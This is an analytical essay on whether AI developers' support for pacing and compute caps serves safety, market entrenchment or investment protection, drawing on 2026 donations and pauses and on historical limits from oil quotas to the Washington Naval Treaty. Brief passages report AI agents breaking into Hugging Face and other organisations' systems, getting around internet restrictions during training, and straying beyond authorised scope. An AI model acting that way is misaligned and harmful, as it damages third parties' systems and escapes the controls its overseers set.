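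Brockman later backed out of giving another $25 million. Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that he said the super PAC had become a "distraction" at OpenAI. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's employees had objected strongly after the Bores race. By November he was calling for limits. His original donation fits the investment account very well. The withdrawal is harder to explain, since he may have changed his mind or just found the donation too unpopular with staff.

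Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants stricter oversight. That $40 million was half of what the nonprofit had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The wider Public First network says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, including $15 million for Bores, compared with at least $54 million from Leading the Future. Ten of the network's 17 congressional candidates won, as did at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48, though many of the latter held safe seats.

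Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that Anthropic barred Public First Action from using the company's first gift to influence federal elections. Nearly everyone had assumed otherwise for months. The restrictions on the second gift also cover state and local races, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*.

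Even with the restriction, Anthropic's $40 million can indirectly support election work. A nonprofit of this type usually has to keep election work below half of its spending, so spending the $40 million on public education would allow it to spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections. Amodei also personally gave $1 million to a linked super PAC, and Anthropic employees gave another $2.15 million in a single quarter.

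Employees at both companies have also given directly to campaigns. By the end of March, Anthropic's staff had given more than $880,000 and OpenAI's more than $300,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Many of the largest donors at OpenAI seemed to work on safety.

Anthropic's donations are hard to explain as an attempt to protect its investment in compute. But they don't show whether it wants to hold back rivals or escape a race, since either motive would lead it to fund people who favour regulation. They were also cheap for Anthropic, as the $40 million is about 0.03% of the cash and short-term investments it held in September. Other gifts were partisan, such as the $900,000 that went to California Democrats and get-out-the-vote work days before the election, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic’s $900,000 California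 Democrats donation explained* (2026).

### Retreats, pauses and delays

Twelve days after Anthropic announced its first $20 million gift, a new version of its safety policy took effect. Under the old policy, Anthropic had promised to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new one, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The race account predicts this kind of retreat, because a company that can't slow down alone shouldn't promise to. The investment account explains it just as well, since Anthropic signed most of its compute commitments in 2026 and a long pause would have left it paying for them with fewer new products to sell.

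Anthropic did make a sacrifice alone that year by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts. If he is right, this was one of the largest sacrifices any leading developer has made for safety. However, Anthropic gave selected companies and government users access in the meantime. A developer that keeps its best model private can also use it for research while stopping rivals from training on its answers.

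After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused more training, along with other uses of its most capable models that involved outside tools. The Press Trust of India tied this pause to an agent that had got around internet restrictions during a training run. OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters.

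All three accounts can explain these pauses. A company has strong commercial reasons not to release a model that might attack other people's computers when it is preparing to sell shares and the Federal Trade Commission is asking about its safety incidents. But the pauses weaken the broad claim that no leading developer can slow down unless its rivals do too. OpenAI lost weeks of training and a planned product, and it remained at the frontier.

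Anthropic's delay is more interesting because no accident prompted it. The company moved the start of its next large training run from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if its safety and security work wasn't good enough by then, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Dozens of technical staff moved from improving models to alignment and security, with more than 100 to follow, according to Freedom Bunker (2026).

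The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the run begin. It also notes that the October prospectus had already listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. It still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

The delay may also have cost Anthropic less than it seems. Its revenue is about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would raise that by a fifth, selling it six weeks later would cost roughly $1.6 billion. But smaller-scale research continued, so the release may slip by less than six weeks. Anthropic could also use the idle chips to serve customers or to replace some of the capacity it rents at short notice. Part of the aim was to stop thieves from copying the model's parameters, which any company would want regardless of its views on the pace of AI.

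The 14-day waiting rule is better evidence for telling the accounts apart. Anthropic accepts a short wait alone while asking the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days, as the race account predicts. The longer wait would also be awkward for a company trying to entrench its lead. Amodei says the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart, so a wait of two or three months could use up most of a lead, at least if followers could keep using their older models. The weakness of Anthropic's own rule is that it exempts safety work and the company decides what counts as safety work.

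In November, OpenAI published data showing its log-perplexity falling from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 recently, according to Hindustan Times. Pachocki acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Disclosing this information fits the race account better than the other two. But OpenAI measured its models on a private sample of its own code, so it would control the test if an industry limit were based on it. OpenAI also expects its monitoring tools to weaken at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70, and a first limit set there would still leave it room to improve its models before it had to stop.

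### What went ahead in the same months

Both companies kept releasing models and adding computing capacity while they were calling for a slower frontier:

| 2026 | Held back | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| September | OpenAI pauses more training and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Sol, minutes apart |
| October | Anthropic discloses a training delay of more than a month | Lenders agree to fund $63 billion of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic |
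| November | Anthropic adopts the 14-day wait and pauses general releases | Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and its stated commitments reach $900.9 billion |

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 ten days before it listed its shares. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told CNBC. That fairly describes what Amodei had asked for, and a company in a race would keep selling until its rivals agreed to slow down. But Anthropic's restraint had not yet interrupted the products that bring in its revenue.

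### Meta and Google

Meta has opposed a shared slowdown. In September, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry didn't need one, citing Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He said developers could police themselves without needing anyone's permission or a cartel.

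Meta also planned to put $65 million into two super PACs for state races, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The larger one aims partly to counter state regulation of AI, according to Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025).

Meta could use the savings from a truce. It spent $34.9 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter, and its free cash flow was negative by $2.1 billion, according to Meta (2026). Yet it raised the bottom of its planned spending range for the year from $130 billion to $135 billion. It had also just launched Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model. A rich challenger that has only just reached the frontier has a lot to lose from a limit, so Meta's opposition fits both the entrenchment and the investment accounts, but counts against the idea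 that every developer secretly wants to spend less.

Google has said less about limits and doesn't seem to have announced any delay for the sake of pacing. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Its ordinary corporate PAC gives to candidates of both parties.

This pattern gives some support to the entrenchment account, because the two companies that have called loudest for a slowdown would also gain most from a developer-specific cap. But neither has asked for such a cap, and both have seen their own models break into other organisations' systems, which could frighten a company's leaders even if they had no rivals to hold back.

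### Why support for an unlikely law is weak evidence

A company pays for supporting a law only to the extent that its support makes the law more likely:

expected cost of support = increase in the chance of passage × cost to the company if the law passes

Suppose a growth cap would cost a developer $20 billion. The expected cost of supporting it is $200 million if that support raises the chance of passage from 2% to 3%, and $4 billion if it raises the chance from 30% to 50%. In both cases, the developer immediately gets the benefits of looking responsible.

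Those benefits are real. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Support for regulation is also popular, since by election day two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

Until recently, strict federal limits were closer to the 2% case. When Amodei asked in June for a government power to block dangerous models, Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that his ideas went well beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. In September, President Trump dismissed the call for pacing. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Even the FRONTIER Act, which contains no cap, hadn't had a hearing by mid-September.

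For the same reason, a company that opposes a bill with no chance of passing reveals little about what it would do if the bill could pass. Companies' responses to SB 1047 are more informative than most of their later statements because the bill nearly became law. A numeric cap that could realistically pass would be a much harder test, because developers would have to say what growth factor and starting level they could accept, and their lobbyists would have to ask for the same numbers in private.

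## Limits on output and advertising that raised incumbents' profits

No government has capped training compute, so nobody can check how a cap changes developers' profits. But governments have limited other things that companies sell or spend money on, and in three American cases established firms seem to have earned more than they would have without the limit: oil quotas from the 1930s, the ban on broadcast cigarette advertising that took effect in 1971, and the restraint on Japanese car exports that began in 1981.

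### Oil production quotas

In Texas in 1930, a landowner could keep all the oil from his wells, even if it had flowed from beneath a neighbour's land. Anyone who waited lost oil to the neighbours, so everyone pumped as fast as they could. That autumn a prospector found the enormous East Texas field, and small operators rushed to drill into it. Within a year the price of a barrel had fallen from about a dollar to as little as 10 cents.

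The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulated oil as well as railways, responded with prorationing. It capped the state's total output and gave each well a share. At first it could legally do this only to prevent physical waste, such as the loss of underground pressure that comes from pumping too fast. In 1932 the legislature also let it match output to market demand, which in practice supported the price.

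The major oil companies generally wanted the limits, because the flood of new oil had made their older, costlier fields nearly worthless. Many independent operators in East Texas opposed them, since they had cheap wells and debts to repay. In August 1931 Governor Ross Sterling, a founder of Humble Oil, sent the National Guard to shut down the field. Critics of the leading AI developers would recognise how established firms wanted the state to hold back newcomers who had found a cheaper source of supply. But pumping too fast also damaged the field, so a public-spirited regulator might have imposed some limit anyway.

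The quotas were hard to enforce. Operators sold "hot oil" (oil pumped beyond the state's limits) even after the federal government banned shipping it across state lines in 1933. They pumped at night and laid hidden pipelines, and at least one dispensed stored oil through bathroom taps, according to *Historical Transformations in the Oil Price Regime*. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in January 1935. Within weeks, Congress replaced it with the Connally Hot Oil Act, which used federal power to enforce the states' quotas.

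The result was a cartel that governments ran until 1972. Libecap (1989), in *The Political Economy of Crude Oil Cartelization in the United States, 1933–1972*, found that the cartel raised and stabilised prices more than the industry's earlier private efforts had. But he found that politics shaped the quotas, moving production from low-cost to high-cost producers and raising the cost of producing oil.

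Texas law shows how this happened. It protected wells with low output from cuts, so larger wells had to cut more. Suppose the state limits output to 1,000 barrels a day, which sell for $1 each. Ten large wells could produce all of it for 20 cents a barrel and make a daily profit of $800. If 40 small wells may each pump 10 barrels a day at a cost of 80 cents a barrel, the large wells can produce only 600 barrels, and their profit falls to $480. The small wells make a profit of $80, and the other $240 covers the extra cost of producing 400 barrels from small wells.

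Such a rule also rewards people for drilling more small wells, so a quota can raise prices without keeping newcomers out. By the early 1960s the commission was letting larger wells run only about eight days a month. Texans elected the commissioners, and the small producers had many votes. Stigler found the same favouritism in the oil import quotas of 1959, which protected this cartel from cheap foreign oil.

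Political pressure also kept Texas from acting as the swing producer, which adjusts its own output to hold the price steady for everyone. *Political Constraints on Government Cartelization* (Smith and Libecap, 2001) studies this problem in Texas and Saudi Arabia. An AI leader that slowed down alone would be in a position similar to a swing producer's.

An oil quota reduces how much customers can buy, whereas a cap on training would free compute for serving AI customers. A limit on the number of chips would be much closer to an oil quota.

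### Cigarette advertising on television and radio

Advertising is more like training, because companies do much of both to keep up with each other. In April 1970 President Nixon signed a law that banned cigarette advertisements on television and radio starting 2 January 1971. Broadcasting had accounted for about 70% of the industry's marketing. Manufacturers could still advertise in print and on billboards, and could spend as much as they liked on coupons and payments to shops.

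Health campaigners wanted the ban on broadcast cigarette advertising, and the manufacturers put up little resistance. In 1969 the manufacturers had offered to stop advertising on air together if Congress protected them from antitrust suits, much as Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver before developers discussed limits on pace. Iwasaki and Tremblay (2009), in *The effect of marketing regulations on efficiency*, explain the manufacturers' willingness as a prisoner's dilemma, because broadcast advertising mostly took smokers from other brands.

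The manufacturers had another reason to accept the ban. Federal rules had required stations that ran cigarette advertisements to run anti-smoking messages too, and those messages went off the air with the advertisements. A 1979 article in the Cato Institute's archive presents the ban as a neat example of an industry using regulation for its own purposes. Broadcasters lost the advertising revenue, while cigarette sales rose at first, according to EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban*. The broadcasters had profited from competition among their customers, as chipmakers do in the AI race.

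To measure the savings, Iwasaki and Tremblay compared the industry's costs in each year from 1963 to 2002 with the lowest cost at which it could have achieved the same sales. They inferred that lowest cost from the industry's own record in other years. The average share of costs that the industry could have avoided was:

| Period | Avoidable share of costs |
|---|---|
| 1963–1970, before the ban | 20% |
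| 1971–1986, after the ban | 10% |
| 1987–1998, heavier spending on promotions | 23% |
| 1999–2002, after a legal settlement restricted marketing further | 5% |

The fall after 1970 is consistent with the ban having ended a costly race, but the rise after 1986 suggests that the race came back in another form, as companies spent heavily on discounts and promotions. The ban's effect on total costs is also uncertain. In estimates that allowed for changes in demand and costs, its effect on marketing efficiency remained statistically significant, but its effect on overall costs did not.

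Advertising budgets recovered even sooner. Qi (2013), in *The impact of advertising regulation on industry*, found that spending fell sharply after the ban but passed its old level within five years. In Qi's model, 74% of the later increase came from the way competition in the industry developed over time and 26% from learning, presumably because companies got better at using the media they had left.

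Economists disagree about how much of the saving became profit. Iwasaki and Tremblay report that Eckard found a significant increase in the industry's profits, and a 1988 study of share prices reached a similar conclusion. But two later share-price studies, from 1991 and 1999, found no gain for tobacco shareholders. Other events also affect profits and share prices, so neither method can settle the question. The manufacturers probably saved money for a few years, but the evidence for a lasting gain is much weaker.

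The ban may have protected established brands even if the savings didn't last. *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (Eckard, 1991) concluded that the ban reduced competition among cigarette companies. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (Holak and Reddy, 1986) found that smokers became significantly more likely to keep buying the same brand. A new brand needs advertising more than a famous one does, because people have to learn that it exists. *Advertising Restrictions and Competition in the Children's Breakfast Cereal Industry* found that Quebec's ban on advertising to children helped older cereal brands gain market share from newer ones.

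A common ceiling on training may not treat all AI developers fairly. The cigarette advertising ban applied the same ceiling of zero to every company, yet it favoured brands that people already knew. The leading AI developers also have famous products, and a ceiling on training would not take away their existing customers. But the cigarette ban's effect on market shares seems to have been modest, since Iwasaki and Tremblay say that the industry's concentration remained stable throughout the period they studied.

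Cigarette companies also kept competing on price. Holak and Reddy found that demand became more sensitive to price after the ban. *Advertising bans* (Motta, 2011) offers a reason: advertising can make similar products seem different, which lets companies charge more, so a ban may lower prices. By the same reasoning, a common compute cap that made AI models more alike would reduce the leaders' profits and help their customers.

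Cigarette advertising and AI training differ most in what the spending achieves. Gallet (1999), in *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior*, found that cigarette advertising had no significant effect on total demand, though it stimulated competition before the ban. Training brings in new customers, so a cap could shrink the market. Cigarette advertising had some value too. *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* (*Regulation*, 1986) argued that competition over health claims had rapidly improved cigarette design until federal restrictions on advertising content halted the improvements.

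Cigarette makers also didn't have to keep paying for television advertising for a decade after they dropped it. AI developers with take-or-pay contracts would save much less at first, because they would still have to pay for compute they didn't use.

### Japanese car exports

The restraint on Japanese cars limited sales, like the oil quotas, but gave each company its own allowance. In May 1981 Japan announced that it would export no more than 1.68 million cars to the United States in the year that began in April, 7.7% fewer than the year before. It kept that limit for three years, then raised it to 1.85 million and later to 2.3 million, and ended the restraint in 1994.

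Sales of American-made cars fell 21% between 1979 and 1980, and employment in the industry fell 20%, according to the US International Trade Commission. Ford and the autoworkers' union petitioned the commission for protection from imports (Nelson, *The Political Economy of U.S. Automobile Protection*, 1996). The commission refused by three votes to two because it found that the recession had hurt the industry more than imports had.

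General Motors wouldn't support the petition, partly because it planned to import small Japanese cars and sell them under its own name. Chrysler stayed out of it after receiving federal loan guarantees. But by February 1981, the heads of all the American carmakers had asked President Reagan to persuade Japan to cut its exports. Senators threatened a compulsory quota of 1.6 million cars. Reagan wanted to keep his reputation as a free trader, so his envoy made no formal demand and instead told the Japanese whether their offers would satisfy Congress.

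Like the cigarette makers, Japan's carmakers needed legal protection. If they had agreed among themselves to sell fewer cars, American courts could have treated them as a cartel, so Japanese officials consulted the US Justice Department before the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) imposed the limits.

Nelson concludes that the limit didn't restrict sales in its first two years, because Americans were buying so few cars. When demand recovered in 1983 and 1984, prices and profits rose sharply. The average export price of a Japanese car rose from $4,300 in 1980 to $6,800 in 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM, Chrysler to Get at Least One-Third of Increased Exports*. Some of that 58% increase reflects inflation and better cars. A company that can sell only a fixed number of cars earns more by selling expensive ones, and Toyota's *U.S. Sales Structure Strengthened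 amid Voluntary Restraints* describes how the company changed its range of models to earn more from each car.

The economist Robert Crandall estimated that the restraint added $1,000 to the price of each Japanese car in 1984, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Costly Truth About Auto Import Quotas*. Another of his estimates is $1,500 to $2,500. American carmakers' profits rose from $6.1 billion in 1983 to $10 billion in 1984, though the economic recovery must explain part of that increase.

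The restraint also enriched the Japanese carmakers it was supposed to hold back. They were making an average profit of $2,200 on each car they sold in the United States, far more than at home, or about $4.1 billion a year on 1.85 million cars. Nelson cites an estimate that the restraint itself transferred around $2 billion to them. They spent much of the money on research and new models, which helped them compete with American carmakers in larger, more profitable cars, a market the Americans had hoped to keep for themselves.

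A tariff would have given the US government much of the extra money that car buyers paid under the export restraint. *Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles* (Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes, 1999) therefore evaluated the forgone tariff revenue as well as the effects on consumers and company profits. A government that gave away training allowances would likewise forgo the revenue from selling them.

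MITI divided the total among carmakers according to their exports in 1979 and 1980, which protected the largest exporters from the smaller ones. Subaru could not sell more cars than its allowance however much Americans liked them. The smaller companies complained that this unfairly stopped them from growing, and in 1985 MITI planned to give them larger increases:

| Company | Planned increase in its 1985 quota |
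|---|---|
| Toyota | 12.5% |
| Nissan | 12.5% |
| Honda | 15% |
| Mazda | 32.4% |
| Fuji (maker of Subaru) | 53.4% |

By these figures, Toyota had been allowed 7.2 cars for every one of Fuji's, and the new plan would reduce this to 5.3. Cutting the ratio by about a quarter took four years and a much larger total quota. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Isuzu was still complaining "bitterly" about the restraints. A cap set separately for each AI developer would hold back a challenger in the same way.

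Korean carmakers, which the limit didn't cover, moved into the cheap end of the market as the large Japanese firms left it. The Japanese firms got around the limit by building cars in the United States, because those cars didn't count as exports. American Compass' *The cap on cars from Japan, the rescue of Detroit* treats the new factories as the policy's great success. A cap that covered only American AI developers would similarly leave room for Chinese ones, and a cap that covered only training runs at American sites would encourage developers to train abroad.

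The car quota is a good comparison for a cap on training compute in how it was divided among companies, but a poor one in other respects. American carmakers asked for a limit on their foreign rivals, whereas Amodei and Altman have asked for limits that would cover their own companies. Fuji's quota also directly fixed its American sales of imported cars, whereas a developer with a small training allowance could still win customers from a larger one if it had better methods, as Moonshot's results suggest.

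### Higher prices or lower spending

Suppose an industry sells 100 units at $10 each and spends $5 a unit on production and $200 on advertising. A quota that cuts sales by 10% raises the price by 23% if the elasticity of demand is 0.5. A rule that halves advertising leaves sales and prices unchanged if the advertising only moved customers between companies.

| | Price | Revenue | Production | Advertising | Profit |
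|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $10.00 | $1,000 | $500 | $200 | $300 |
| Output cut by 10% | $12.35 | $1,111 | $450 | $200 | $461 |
| Advertising halved | $10.00 | $1,000 | $500 | $100 | $400 |
| Spending returns in other forms | $10.00 | $1,000 | $500 | $200 | $300 |

The quota raised profits by making customers pay more for fewer units, while the advertising limit did so by cutting what companies spent with broadcasters and other sellers of advertising. A cap on training growth would be closer to the advertising limit, so much of the gain would come from revenue lost by chipmakers and other suppliers. Customers could also lose if the cap delayed better models.

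The last row should worry a leading developer that hopes to save money. After 1971, the cigarette companies competed in whatever ways the law still allowed. AI developers could do the same by spending more on experiments and researchers' salaries. A cap on the largest runs alone would probably save them much less than the contest model predicts, because that model assumes the law limits everything they spend on winning. A broader limit on research compute would save more, but it would be harder to enforce and would also slow useful research.

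A developer-specific cap offers the leaders a more lasting advantage if officials keep the original shares. In both cases with quotas, officials came under pressure to favour smaller firms. MITI planned larger increases for the companies that had complained, and Texas protected wells that could barely cover their costs. Small AI developers would have the same reason to lobby for bigger allowances, and an elected government might well agree. A cap that a leader supported to protect its position could therefore end up helping its rivals catch up within a few years.

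## Phase-outs, emissions caps and naval limits that incumbents accepted or fought

Oil companies, cigarette makers and carmakers could keep selling the product the government had limited, often at a better profit. It is harder to explain why anyone would accept a limit that makes a large investment worthless. DuPont eventually accepted one on its ozone-destroying chemicals, and in 1922 five governments agreed to scrap warships they had already paid for. American companies split over a proposed cap on carbon emissions, which failed.

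### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont owned more than half of America's capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. It promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, but argued against restrictions until then, warning that the industries involved employed more than 200,000 Americans.

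*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont lost the first fight over CFCs. Johnson Wax dropped CFCs from its sprays in 1975, other consumer companies followed, and the US government then banned most of the remaining use in aerosols. European governments didn't, and American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. They also had too many factories, which kept inflation-adjusted CFC prices flat for more than a decade.

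By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had found several substitutes for CFCs, but these were either too toxic or too expensive to compete. The company stopped funding the research in the early 1980s, when estimates of future ozone loss had fallen to 2–4% and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules.

In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nobody yet knew the cause, but the hole frightened the public far more than a gradual decline had. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began modelling the growth in CFC production and found that it would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were saying that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from building up. That September, DuPont announced its support for an international limit.

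Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later, agreeing to halve CFC production by the end of the century. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone had already thinned over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000. Developing countries could have undermined the agreement by staying out, so the industrialised countries promised a fund to help them switch to substitutes.

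### Whether DuPont changed its mind for profit

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont expected to make money from the CFC phase-out. It projected that substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the two main CFCs. DuPont hoped to meet up to 40% of future demand with HCFCs, a group of substitutes that do less damage to ozone. At those prices, 40 tonnes of substitute would bring in two to four times as much revenue as 100 tonnes of CFCs. Fewer companies could make the substitutes, so profit margins would also be higher. Customers wouldn't buy the substitutes while CFCs were available, but most would pay once CFCs were gone, because the gas was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

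A DuPont manager later said that in his industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle" (*Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, MIT Sloan Management Review). DuPont's CFC patents expired in the 1940s, according to Smith (1998) in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, so a more popular version of the profit explanation, that DuPont wanted a ban because its patents were running out, is probably wrong.

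DuPont's executives said they had followed the science. One told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects in the week before the company announced the 1988 phase-out. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) also puts more weight on science and the threat of regulation than on profit.

The timing supports Parson's emphasis. In 1980 the EPA proposed to ban CFCs eventually, which would have created an American market for substitutes. DuPont helped organise an industry alliance to fight the proposal, so the hope of selling substitutes was evidently not enough to win its support. By 1986 the evidence looked much worse, and DuPont's environmental manager and the alliance's director both thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. An international treaty would be slower and milder than those rules, and it would also bind European producers.

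But science can't be the whole explanation either. When DuPont backed the Montreal Protocol, it said the evidence justified a limit but not an immediate cut. Its support also depended on assurances that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage, which was a commercial concern. Most likely, the threat of regulation determined when DuPont changed its position, and the substitutes made the change affordable.

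The large chemical companies gained from the treaty, while small producers, especially in developing countries, lost because they couldn't make the substitutes. Critics of an AI cap fear that it would entrench large companies in the same way. Yet DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Electronics companies switched to cleaning their circuit boards with water-based solutions, or found ways to avoid cleaning them, instead of waiting for DuPont's new solvents. DuPont therefore lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress also taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and limited HCFCs, including an eventual ban on the most widely used one. An AI developer that helps write a mild cap would similarly risk legislators tightening it later.

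### Free allowances and the Waxman-Markey bill

DuPont also joined the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), a group of companies and environmental organisations that asked Congress in 2007 to limit greenhouse gas emissions. By January 2009 it had 32 members, including General Electric, ConocoPhillips, Duke Energy and General Motors, according to Mufson (2009), in *U.S. Climate Action Partnership Announces Its Cap and Trade Plan*.

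USCAP's *A Blueprint for Legislative Action* (2009) proposed to cut American emissions to 80% below their 2005 level by 2050, but would have allowed emissions in 2012 to be anywhere from 3% below that level to 2% above it. At first, companies could cover 2 billion tons of emissions a year with offsets, paying for reductions outside the cap, for instance by preserving forests. USCAP wanted to give away a significant portion of the allowances at first and phase out the free ones over time. About 40% of their value would go to local electricity and gas distributors, to hold down their customers' bills.

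The Waxman-Markey bill, which Democrats introduced in the House that spring, followed a similar plan. It would have cut covered emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below it by 2050. The government would have given away 83% of the allowances in 2020, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Senate Can Strengthen Climate Legislation by Reducing Corporate Welfare*. The Congressional Budget Office expected the government to be selling about 70% of them by 2035.

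Critics called this a giveaway to polluters, but the economist Robert Stavins calculated in Grist's *The wonderful politics of cap and trade* that private industry would keep only about 17% of the allowances' value over the life of the programme. The rest would go to public purposes or to consumers, often through distributors that had to pass on the benefit.

Goulder, Hafstead and Dworsky (2009), in *Impacts of Alternative Emissions Allowance Allocation Methods under a Federal Cap-and-Trade Program*, found that giving away fewer than 15% of allowances would generally prevent losses in the eight industries that would otherwise suffer most. So few would be enough because industries could pass most of the cost on to their customers. Suppose an industry emits 100 tons of carbon dioxide and an allowance for each ton costs $20. If it has to buy them all, it pays $2,000 and raises its prices enough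 to recover $1,700. If the government gives it 15 allowances, worth $300, it breaks even. If the government gives it all 100, it still raises its prices, because each allowance it uses is one it could have sold, and it gains $1,700.

Companies in the same industry can differ widely from the average. Electricity generators that burned a lot of coal wanted allowances in proportion to their emissions, while cleaner generators objected to subsidising dirtier rivals. The head of FPL Group, which owned cleaner plants, complained that an earlier Senate bill gave the biggest emitters "billions of dollars of free allowances they don't need", according to Power Magazine.

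In *Estimating the Cost of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets and Lobbying Records*, Meng (2013) used share prices to work out which companies investors expected a cap-and-trade law to hurt. From May 2009, people could bet online on whether such a law would pass by the end of 2010. If the odds rose by 10 percentage points and a company's shares fell 1% more than market-wide movements explained, investors apparently expected the law to reduce the company's value by about 10%. Meng estimated that listed companies would lose $150 billion in total.

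The same method suggests that compensation worked. The bill gave free allowances to manufacturing sectors that spent more than a set share of their output on energy. Meng compared companies above and below that threshold and found that those due to receive allowances gained value relative to the others.

### Why the bill died

The House passed the bill on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats against, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 477*, so four supporters could have defeated it by switching sides. The Senate never voted on a comparable bill and abandoned the effort on 22 July 2010.

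Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill. *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) combined records of this spending with the share-price method and a model of how lobbying affects votes. It estimated that lobbying reduced the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%.

The companies that expected to gain from the bill spent at least as much on lobbying as those that expected to lose, but the losers' lobbying was more effective. McMahon's *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion* reports that General Electric spent $53.7 million and the Californian utility PG&E almost $50 million, while the largest spenders among the expected losers were FedEx, with $35.8 million, and Boeing, with $27.7 million. Meng and Rode couldn't tell whether the losers organised better, knew more about the bill's effects or had more influence through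 other issues.

Duke Energy belonged to USCAP, even though investors expected it to lose from the bill. It may have hoped to bargain for more allowances, or it may have feared stricter regulation by the EPA if the bill failed. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that the EPA could regulate greenhouse gases under existing law, and President Obama later relied on that power. Most of the expected losers seem to have preferred the risk of EPA regulation to the bill.

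Lobbying can't fully explain the defeat. Meng and Rode estimate that the bill would have had a 45% chance of failing without any lobbying, though their estimate omits private companies and campaign groups. The Democrats lost the 60 votes they needed to end debate when Senator Ted Kennedy died and a Republican won his seat. Obama also put health care first, international climate talks in Copenhagen produced no binding agreement, and Lindsey Graham, the main Republican negotiator, withdrew his support in April 2010.

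Meng and Rode concluded that governments could improve a bill's chances of passing by giving more free permits to the companies likely to lobby against it, though they said this could be unpopular (Gabbatiss, 2019, *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds*). For an AI cap, the opponents who most need persuading might be chipmakers, which would have no use for permits to train models unless they could sell those permits.

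Stavins's main objection to the bill was that it would have given some industries allowances based on their current output, which would have rewarded them for producing more. A compute cap set separately for each AI developer would have the same flaw if each year's limit depended on the developer's largest training run the year before, because a company might protect its future limit by training a bigger model than it needed.

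### The Washington Naval Treaty

Governments have also accepted limits on themselves. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that none of them could comfortably afford. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It fixed the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) that each could keep:

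| Country | Capital ships, in tons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

The treaty also barred the signatories from building new capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions. They scrapped old ships and others still under construction. Nobody compensated them, but each lost less by scrapping a battleship if its rivals were scrapping theirs.

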